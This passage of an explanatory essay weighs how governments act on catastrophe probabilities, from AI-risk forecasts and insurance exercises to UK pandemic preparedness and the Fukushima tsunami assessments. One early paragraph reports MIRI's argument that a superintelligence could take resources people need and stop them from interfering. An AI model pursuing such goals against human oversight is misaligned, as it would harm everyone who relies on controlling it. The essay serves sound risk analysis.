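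The AI models' figures are the median of four forecasts, which ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050. These forecasts deserve some weight because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's standard test in July 2026. But that test consists of ordinary questions, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about rare events applies equally to AI models and people, and the models have probably trained on earlier human forecasts.

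Estimates are much higher for smaller disasters. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. Their examples of catastrophic outcomes were more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These results may be compatible with the estimate of 0.3% by 2030, because fraud could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, only some of it involving AI.

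### People who think catastrophe likely

Several prominent people give much higher numbers than the panel. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

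The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, expects catastrophe if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers cannot be sure what an AI model will pursue, because they train models instead of writing out the models' goals. They argue that a superintelligence with almost any goal could achieve more of it by taking resources that people need and preventing them from interfering. If the first attempt to control it failed, people would not get another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI researchers, concludes that avoiding extinction requires an agreement among all relevant companies and governments to stop the race to build superintelligence.

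Part of the dispute is over whether catastrophe or survival requires a series of events to all happen. If a catastrophe requires five separate failures, each with a 60% chance, its probability is 0.6^5, or about 8%. MIRI thinks survival requires a series of successes. If it needs five, each with the same 60% chance, the probability of survival is about 8% and that of catastrophe is about 92%. Nobody has tested either description on a superintelligence, and critics can reasonably reply that developers will learn from weaker systems. MIRI's high estimate therefore depends on those lessons failing to carry over.

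### How forecasters did on questions with answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had badly underestimated AI progress. When the institute scored the tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Participants had forecast scores on three tests of language models and the date when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%. AI reached the Olympiad standard in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

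Participants underestimated some technologies but expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The same pattern continued after 2022. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that experts had also underestimated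 it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had also underestimated progress, giving AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize standard by the end of 2027. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

The tournament doesn't show that the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction are wrong too, since participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. But the superforecasters' errors do matter for any estimate that assumed slow progress. AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, so it is hard to describe as merely a capable assistant, even though it doesn't yet match the best people at physical work. If the panel's scenarios are a reasonable guide, the evidence since 2022 is a reason to move from its slow-progress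 figures towards its rapid-progress ones, which for 2050 means from 1% towards 5%.

### Planning without an agreed probability

Governments can learn a good deal about a disaster before anyone agrees on how likely it is. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying an exercise that the US Treasury uses for terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers had too little data to price terrorism insurance, so Congress agreed in 2002 to share the largest losses with them. Since 2016 the Treasury has run the exercise, known as a "data call", in which it describes an imaginary attack in detail and insurers estimate what they would have to pay.

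In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that the cloud service is back within a week. Each insurer then adds up the claims under its policies for damaged property, interrupted business and disability, and calculates how much it would pay and how much the government would. All but the smallest insurers must take part. Losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion. The terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

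An AI catastrophe might involve an engineered pathogen or a failure that spreads through the banks. Insurers already know how to estimate many of the resulting losses, whether or not AI caused them. Carpenter and colleagues also expect that underwriting would calm some fears by giving less weight to the least plausible scenarios.

The terrorism exercise asks for the size of a loss, however, and expected loss also needs a probability. *Dark Speculation* goes further and would have underwriters estimate both. It borrows a standard insurance model, in which the total loss up to time t is

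X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

If disasters arrive at a steady rate, the expected loss per year is that rate multiplied by the average loss per disaster. One team would write scenarios and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probabilities, so that the writers' enthusiasm did not inflate the estimates. Repeating the process would gradually identify disasters that no one had imagined before. It would not create a record of real disasters, and the underwriters' probabilities would still be judgements.

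A loss estimate alone can show how likely a disaster must be to justify a precaution. If a disaster would cost $240 billion, a $100 million measure that halved its chance for a year would be worth its cost if that chance would otherwise be above about 1 in 1,200. The method suits disasters that leave insurers and courts functioning, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be far larger than a terrorist attack and trigger other disasters. Insurers are already cautious about much smaller losses. EconoFact reports that they lack reliable data on AI incidents and that OpenAI has struggled to buy as much insurance as it may need.

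A pre-mortem starts from the assumption that a disaster has happened and works backwards to the decisions that led to it. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard Kennedy School in October 2026, applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and his co-authors trace how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute, describe two possible attacks, and make nine falsifiable predictions. In Pazzanese's interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defined a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He hoped the work would help prevent such an attack, or at least a second one.

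Casper predicts that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. This excludes only well-guarded closed models, and after an attack people may be quick to call any safeguard poor. But officials can use the prediction to decide where to look now, without a probability for the attack. A pre-mortem is less useful for deciding how much to spend, because a vivid account of how something could happen doesn't make it more likely.

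### Which decisions depend on the number

Estimates for this century range from 0.12%, among the sceptics in the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, to 50% or more, and they don't all describe the same event. In an outline of AI risk assessment published in Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher suggested first working out how high the probability would have to be to change a decision, and only then trying to estimate it.

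A $10 billion safety programme would be worth its cost if it removed about one-eightieth of the risk on the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, or only about 1 part in 13,000 on the concerned group's 20%. This calculation counts only American lives, at $10 million each. For simplicity, it treats an existential catastrophe as the death of everyone, spreads the risk evenly up to 2100 and discounts later losses by 7% a year. Both groups could support the programme if they thought the research would work at all. The same is true of cheaper measures such as incident reporting and tests for dangerous abilities, which also help with smaller disasters that forecasters consider quite likely.

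On the sceptics' estimate, spending 1% of American GDP for a year, or about $290 billion, would be worthwhile only if it removed more than a third of the century's risk, which is a lot to expect from one year's work. On the concerned group's estimate, it would need to remove only about 1/460 of the risk. A company that promised to keep catastrophic risk below a numerical limit would face a harder problem, since the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 160.

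The choice between building a superintelligence and banning it depends most on the probability of catastrophe. In the economic models by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner, the highest acceptable risk of extinction ranged from 0.28% to 33%, depending on how much people valued extra income and how fast AI made the economy grow. Under all of these assumptions, building it would be acceptable at a risk of 0.12% and unacceptable at Irving's estimate of 50%.

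## What deferral did to pandemic preparedness

Forecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of hundreds, but British officials had a usable figure for pandemics, a base rate of 3% a year. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, they gave him this figure and warned that a pandemic could kill 750,000 people. When COVID-19 reached Britain eighteen months later, the country had no system for testing, tracing or quarantining people in large numbers.

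Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel people to give evidence. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had not finished those preparations.

Multiplying the two figures in Hancock's briefing gives an expected loss of

0.03 × 750,000 = 22,500 deaths a year.

Multiplying 3% by 750,000 overstates the danger, because 3% is the chance of any pandemic and 750,000 is the toll of an exceptionally bad one. If one pandemic in ten killed 750,000 people and the rest killed 50,000 each, the average toll would be 120,000. The expected loss would then be 3,600 deaths a year, which is still about twice the 1,750 or so deaths on Britain's roads in 2019.

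From 2005 until just before COVID-19, officials consistently described pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency risk the country faced.

### One scenario for each kind of danger

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that prepared for emergencies, grouped similar risks instead of trying to list every way a disaster could unfold. For each group, it planned against one "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning a severe but plausible version of the risk. The scenario had to meet a set threshold for likelihood, and its consequences had to be representative of the group.

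The secretariat had two scenarios for infectious diseases, an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of some other new disease. Their assumed death tolls differed enormously.

| Year of assessment | Deaths in an influenza pandemic | Deaths from another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The health department based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread through several countries in 2002 and 2003, with one confirmed case in the UK. An expert committee advised that another emerging disease was "likely", but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. A coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza therefore had no agreed probability, which made it hard to fit into a system with a likelihood threshold. Officials also assumed that the influenza scenario would represent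 every kind of pandemic well enough, so they saw no need for another pandemic scenario.

A rough guess would have been better than leaving the possibility out. If officials had given a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance to a non-influenza pandemic that killed 200,000 people, fewer than COVID-19 later killed in the UK, the expected loss would have been 200 deaths a year. That is as many as the official scenario for new diseases would cause if it happened every year.

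The omission mattered because the two scenarios led to different preparations. Planners assumed that nobody could stop an influenza pandemic from spreading, so they concentrated on treating the sick and managing the dead. For other new diseases, they assumed that the outbreak would be small and that contact tracing would contain it. Four new treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases had eight beds between them. Nobody planned to trace and isolate the contacts of thousands of patients.

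Some officials had noticed the lack of attention to prevention. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, raised it with the prime minister in 2013 and with Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014. He told the Inquiry that he was beginning to sound like "a broken record". The risk assessments of 2008 to 2019 repeatedly stated that a national plan for SARS existed. Hallett asked the government for the plan but never received one, and was not satisfied that there had ever been one.

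Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything. Preparing several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and her unit "did not realistically have the capacity". Her approach was to use a few scenarios to identify what the country needed and then adapt quickly to whatever happened.

That is a sensible way to use a small staff, and it resembles the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI. But it works only if the chosen scenarios require the right range of capabilities. Neither of the disease scenarios required mass testing, so when COVID-19 arrived there was little to adapt. Planning for one more scenario, a coronavirus as infectious as influenza, would have revealed most of the missing capabilities.

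### How much likelihood should count

In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the government's method and advised that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, because officials often cannot estimate it with confidence. It recommended that they consider each danger's impact and how well the country could prevent it or cope with it. Hallett agreed that likelihood should carry less weight, since governments should plan for unlikely events too. Oliver Letwin, a former minister who had worked on resilience, made the same case to the Inquiry, pointing out that even a very unlikely event can have a huge impact if it happens.

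Letwin's argument is too broad on its own, because it applies equally to a giant asteroid and to the threats in Pascal's mugging. A government needs some reason to leave some risks out. The Academy's idea of considering preparedness helps, because a country with no tests or plans for a disease can probably make cheap improvements of the kind it has already made for influenza. Giving likelihood less weight makes most sense when nobody knows the probability, as with a pandemic coronavirus then and an AI catastrophe now. Where officials have a decent base rate, ignoring it would discard information.

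Hallett rejected the claim, made to the Inquiry by several witnesses and government departments, that COVID-19 had been a "black swan", an unprecedented catastrophe that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. SARS had already shown that a new coronavirus could pass from person to person, and so had Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadlier coronavirus disease that caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015. In 2017 the World Health Organization (WHO) listed both among the diseases that most urgently needed research. The next year it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an infection not yet discovered.

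Any disaster looks more foreseeable once it has happened, and Letwin cautioned that no amount of planning would eliminate surprises. But some warnings were old and specific. In 2003 Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, wrote that nobody should assume another SARS outbreak was unlikely or would be controllable. He said the UK needed more local laboratory capacity, contact tracers and isolation beds, all of which it lacked in 2020.

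### What the rehearsals found

British governments and health agencies held many pandemic exercises between 2003 and 2018, including two in 2016, and the same weaknesses kept appearing.

In February, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS in England that started with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had managed its outbreak, in which it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, which included developing a test that laboratories could produce on a larger scale, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It completed some of them in part, but not the paper on South Korea or the quarantine comparison. By September it had suspended a separate study of quarantine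 in East Asia in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise".

Exercise Cygnus, in October, was much larger. More than 950 people spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic in its seventh week, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons, including that hospitals and care homes could not take on enough extra patients and that departments were planning separately. They concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

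Ministers met in February 2017 to discuss influenza preparedness. They agreed to consider asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Officials then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work, but its plan left out all three ideas. In August Hammond warned that the programme lacked resources. The ministerial committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

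By then the government had moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, with the pandemic under way, it had still not completed work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. Officials had drafted emergency legislation and done some work on managing deaths, but they had not finished plans for expanding health and social care.

Yellowhammer was only one of the causes. Hallett found that the influenza programme would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway, and a Cabinet Office official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the department to shift its priorities. The former minister Oliver Dowden argued that Yellowhammer had even made the country "match fit" for COVID-19, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. It had also learned more about supply chains and increased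 its stocks of critical medicines. These preparations helped, but they didn't provide the laboratories the country needed.

Uncertainty therefore explains only part of the British failure. Nobody could say how likely a pandemic coronavirus was, and officials left it out of their planning. For influenza, they had estimated the probability, ranked it at the top of the risk register and listed the work still to be done, yet they kept postponing that work for something more urgent. Voters seldom punish a minister for such delays until disaster strikes. A better estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe might not lead to much preparation either.

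Finishing the Cygnus work would have helped only to a limited extent. The exercise assumed a pandemic that had been spreading for weeks, so participants never practised stopping one. They could have acted on all 22 lessons and still had no system for mass testing.

### Panic and neglect

Public health experts describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments increase spending when an outbreak frightens them and then cut it as the memory fades. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government gave state and local health departments about $940 million for emergency preparedness in 2002. By 2017, annual funding had fallen to about $670 million, even before allowing for inflation.

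International aid followed a similar pattern. According to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, donors provided less than $400 million for pandemic preparedness in 2019, under 1% of all development assistance for health. In 2020 they provided $13.7 billion for the response to COVID-19. Countries would have needed some of that money no matter how well they had prepared, since nobody can buy a vaccine against an unknown virus in advance. But laboratories take years to build and staff take years to train, so emergency funding can't provide them in time.

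South Korea and Taiwan kept preparing after their own outbreaks. Following MERS, South Korea added hospital and isolation beds and organised public and private laboratories into a network that could expand testing quickly. In January 2020 it rapidly identified and isolated people who might spread COVID-19. Taiwan, having learned from SARS, combined fast testing and quarantine with early limits on international travel.

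Britain also had a reliable test in January 2020. But it halted widespread community testing by March because it lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, according to *UK Covid Inquiry*, a Hits Radio news story on the Inquiry's findings. For the first three months of the outbreak, policymakers had little data on how fast the virus was spreading.

By the end of 2020, before vaccines could have made much difference, South Korea had reported fewer than 1,000 deaths from COVID-19. The UK, with about 30% more people, had reported more than 70,000. Preparation cannot explain all of that gap. South Korea's only land border is closed, for example, and its citizens had reason to take a new coronavirus seriously because they remembered MERS. But its government also used the laboratories and quarantine methods that British officials had meant to study after Exercise Alice.

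South Korea and Taiwan had also suffered real outbreaks first. Their experience is evidence that governments can learn from a disaster small enough to survive, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to do with AI. Britain could have learned from the same outbreaks, but they mostly happened elsewhere.

### The false alarms of 1976 and 2009

Governments have also made the opposite mistake, acting against a pandemic that never came. In February 1976 a new strain of swine influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when the government suspended the campaign because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.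 Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases in total.

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reviewed the campaign for the US government in 1978. They criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at that point, and for not planning to reconsider as evidence came in. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it, and begun injections only if the virus spread. That would have delayed vaccination somewhat in a real pandemic, but it would have spared healthy people the side effects of a vaccine they turned out not to need. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of pre-agreed trigger for AI.

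In June 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza (swine flu). The next month the British government published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. The country recorded 457 deaths and spent about £1.2 billion on its response. Politicians in the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money. Journalists found that some of the WHO's advisers on influenza drugs had taken fees from the manufacturers, although a review committee under Fineberg later found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. One of the vaccines caused narcolepsy in a small number of people, mostly children.

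The low death toll doesn't prove that the British response was a mistake. If a life is worth £2 million, the government needed to save 600 lives on average to justify spending £1.2 billion. If the worst case had a 10% chance of happening, and the response would have prevented a tenth of its 65,000 deaths, it would have saved 650 lives on average. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response in 2010, called it "proportionate and effective". But she also recorded unease that people could mistake a reasonable worst-case scenario for a prediction. The government had meant the 65,000 figure for planning, but many people saw it as a failed forecast.

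Hine warned that a more severe pandemic would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner, but Hallett thinks the mild 2009 pandemic gave British governments a false sense of security. In 2016, participants in Exercise Cygnus still relied on their memories of 2009 when they should have consulted the plans.

### What had changed by late 2026

In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) broadly accepted Hallett's recommendations but kept some of the practices she had criticised. Departments must now consider several scenarios for each risk, but a reasonable worst case remains the benchmark for building general emergency capabilities. The government also promised to test, by 2026, a risk assessment based on preparedness instead of likelihood. This method could matter for AI, which has begun to appear in national risk registers even though it has no base rate.

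Hallett wanted the Cabinet Office to lead preparations for emergencies that affect the whole country. The government gave it a larger role but left individual departments in the lead. It also declined to write a single strategy for the whole UK, arguing that one would be unwieldy and would not suit the devolved governments' separate responsibilities. Ministers avoided committing to the independent statutory body that Hallett called her most important recommendation (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). That body would have assessed the country's preparedness from outside government, and might have objected when a readiness board stopped meeting for a year.

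The exercises have improved. Exercise Pegasus, held in the autumn of 2025, simulated the spread of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, so participants could not rely on influenza plans. It covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic, whereas Cygnus had begun in week seven of its scenario. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025) lists three separate days for Pegasus between 18 September and 30 October. In a smaller rehearsal beforehand, local emergency planners had complained of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources, according to *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ.

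Hallett recommended publishing the findings of every exercise within three months. The UK government drew on early findings from Pegasus for its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), but scheduled the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the last of the exercise's three days. It had also planned a further phase, on recovery, for 2026.

The new strategy came out in March 2026 and replaced one from 2011 that dealt only with influenza. It sets out improvements for England to make by 2030. The autumn 2024 budget included £460 million for pandemic preparedness and health protection. *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, from HEFMA, an association of health service estates managers, puts the investment behind the strategy at around £1 billion. Even if all of that went on pandemics, preventing 500 deaths would cover the cost, if preventing each death is valued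 at £2 million.

*Are we ready?* (2026), published that November by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, said the government appeared complacent and the UK was underprepared for potentially catastrophic risks. The committee found dozens of resilience plans and bodies, most of them unconnected to the others. It also thought most plans still dealt with one emergency at a time, a weakness Hallett had identified in the assessments from before COVID-19.

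The main international change is the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that WHO member states adopted on 20 May 2025. It cannot take effect until countries agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic data. Countries that supply samples want fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. In September 2026, one of the agreement's architects warned about the effects of further delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Negotiators made substantial progress on access and benefits in November, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

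When the World Bank and its partners launched the Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare, donors had pledged less than $2 billion, though the estimated need was about $10.5 billion a year in additional international finance. Under the timetable in WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments will consider the annex in May 2027, more than seven years after COVID-19 began. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it comes into force.

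## What deferral did to nuclear safety

British officials left a pandemic coronavirus out of their plans partly because nobody could say how likely it was. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, had a method by 1975 for estimating the probability of accidents too rare to estimate from past records. They used it to identify the kind of failure that caused the meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania four years later. In 2008, Japanese engineers calculated that a tsunami could flood the Fukushima Daiichi power plant. Their company was still having the question studied when a tsunami flooded the plant in March 2011.

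### The 1975 study and Three Mile Island

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, used probabilistic risk assessment to add up the probabilities of the failure paths that could end in a meltdown, and estimated the total at about 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the team found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk.

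In 1978 a review group praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted.

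In 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio and the operators had made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and survived. An engineer at the manufacturer asked the company to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small failures to reveal AI's dangers before large ones occur. The Ohio incident did reveal the danger, but the operators who needed the warning never received it.

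Little radiation escaped from Three Mile Island, so the United States could learn from the accident with little harm to the public. The industry founded an institute to inspect plants and share lessons. Regulators demanded better training, and from 1988 they asked every plant's operator to search for the plant's weak points. The 1-in-20,000 estimate now looks optimistic, at least for reactors worldwide. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years, and at least five had suffered severe core damage, or about one for every 2,900 years of operation.

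### A tsunami assessment with a low confidence grade

The designers of Fukushima Daiichi, a Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on an earlier one from Chile. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights. *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a timeline TEPCO issued after the accident, records that TEPCO then raised pumps and made other changes to cope with waves of 5.4 to 5.7 metres.

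That July the government's earthquake research headquarters published an assessment that implied larger waves. Three great tsunami-causing earthquakes had struck along the Japan Trench, a deep fault zone off the coast, in the previous 400 years. None had struck off Fukushima. The headquarters concluded that the next could happen anywhere along the trench, including there. If such earthquakes arrive at random, three in 400 years give a chance over the next 30 years of

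1 − e^(−30 × 3/400) = 0.20,

or 20%. For any particular stretch of the trench, such as the one off Fukushima, the headquarters put the chance at about 6%, which is roughly 0.2% a year.

The Tokyo High Court's published 2025 judgment in a lawsuit by TEPCO shareholders describes much of what officials and TEPCO did next. The Cabinet Office would have preferred to keep the assessment unpublished because it doubted that such thin evidence could justify large investments. It got a warning added to the preface that the figures contained errors. The headquarters later graded its confidence in the location and probability as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D. The grade described the quality of the estimate, so it didn't mean that the danger was small.

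In August 2002 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked TEPCO to calculate how high a wave such an earthquake would send towards the plant. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes. They agreed to ask a seismologist how the headquarters had reached its view, and NISA then accepted TEPCO's proposal to cover the matter in long-term research on tsunami probabilities. TEPCO didn't commission the calculation until 2008.

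### The 15.7-metre calculation

New seismic guidelines in 2006 obliged power companies to recheck their plants. TEPCO's civil engineers expected the reviewers to insist on the 2002 assessment, so in January 2008 they commissioned a tsunami calculation based on it. The consultants took a model of an 1896 earthquake from farther north, moved it to the sea off Fukushima, and chose the conditions that would affect the plant most. The modelled wave reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the ground under reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres high.

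In June the engineers presented this result to the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. Keeping the water out would require a wall about 10 metres high on top of the existing ground, or a lower wall and an offshore breakwater. They told him that the headquarters had given no clear grounds for its view, but that the view could not be ruled out scientifically. He asked for more work on the options and then decided that the Society of Civil Engineers should study the question first, which would take about three years.

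Asking for a second opinion was reasonable because seismologists disagreed. In a 2004 survey, six of them gave an average weight of 0.6 to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 0.4 to the view that it would happen only where one had happened before. But the society was not wholly independent of the power industry. When its tsunami committee drew up the 2002 method, 17 of the committee's 29 members worked for power companies, their affiliates or their contractors. The High Court found no evidence of bias and noted that American regulators ranked the method among the most advanced in the world.

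The plan was weaker on what TEPCO would do in the meantime. Its engineers wrote in a note for other power companies that one problem with accepting the assessment was that nobody could build the necessary defences quickly. But the long construction time was a good reason to start early. Staff at the Japan Atomic Power Company questioned whether the delay was acceptable, though the company eventually agreed to TEPCO's approach. That December, it began extra work at its Tokai No. 2 plant, including an embankment and watertight doors, and finished within ten months. The High Court thought the doors inadequate as waterproofing, but the work shows that a company could take partial measures before the experts had agreed.

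At a meeting of TEPCO's senior management in February 2009, a department head mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. Nobody asked who they were or why they thought so.

TEPCO's recheck of the plant was due that June, but the company privately moved the deadline to January 2016. In the meantime, researchers found new evidence of a great tsunami in the year 869. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed NISA's earthquake-safety section, heard about this research and called TEPCO to a meeting on 7 March 2011, which lasted 30 or 40 minutes. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) describes the three-page paper that TEPCO brought, stamped "handle with care". The paper summarised studies suggesting that a wave as high as 10 metres might hit the plant, and TEPCO promised in it to deliver a new assessment by October. Kobayashi said he had asked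 for a quick response.

Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the buildings. The water destroyed most of the backup generators and much of the wiring. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. More than 22,600 were still displaced in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

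TEPCO defended its earlier decision in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. A spokesman said the 2008 calculation was a voluntary trial that assumed "severe conditions without reasonable wave source models". Nobody had an agreed model of an earthquake off Fukushima, since no such earthquake was on record there. The lack of a model was equally a problem for TEPCO's assumption that one would not happen.

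### What the delay was worth

TEPCO's consultants also estimated the chance of a 10-metre wave. In 2004 they put it at just under 1 in 100,000 a year. They delivered a second estimate, of just under 1 in 10,000, a few weeks after the accident.

A much higher figure became famous in 2011, when Reuters reported that TEPCO engineers had found a roughly 10% chance in 50 years of a wave that would test or overrun the plant's defences. The figure came from a 2006 conference paper, which TEPCO calls a trial analysis, and it rested on the most cautious assumptions. It converts to about 0.2% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/50)). This is compatible with the consultants' estimates because the defences could then withstand waves of only about 6 metres, whereas a wave had to exceed 10 metres to flood the reactor buildings. A 6-metre wave could still have stopped the seawater pumps that helped cool the reactors.

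To give an idea of how much these differences mattered, the table multiplies the accident's cost by three estimates of the yearly chance of flooding. A Tokyo court put that cost at 13.3 trillion yen, counting only decommissioning, compensation and decontamination up to about 2021. The last row is an upper limit because it assumes every great earthquake off Fukushima would flood the plant, which the 2002 assessment did not claim.

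| Basis of the estimate | Yearly chance | Expected loss during a three-year study | Most that complete protection would be worth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants, 2004 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 billion yen | 2.7 billion yen |
| Consultants, 2011 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 billion yen | 27 billion yen |
| Government assessment, 2002 | 1 in 500 | 80 billion yen | 530 billion yen |

TEPCO expected a breakwater to cost tens of billions of yen. That would have been a waste of money on the 2004 estimate but possibly a bargain on the government's figure, so a three-year study could have been worth doing before TEPCO committed to building one. This reasoning doesn't apply to cheap precautions. Spare batteries, mobile pumps and generators on higher ground might have cost a billion yen or so and, if they had worked, would have been worth buying even if the risk was only 1 in 100,000. TEPCO could have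 bought them in 2008 and continued the study.

### Regulators and the loss of all power

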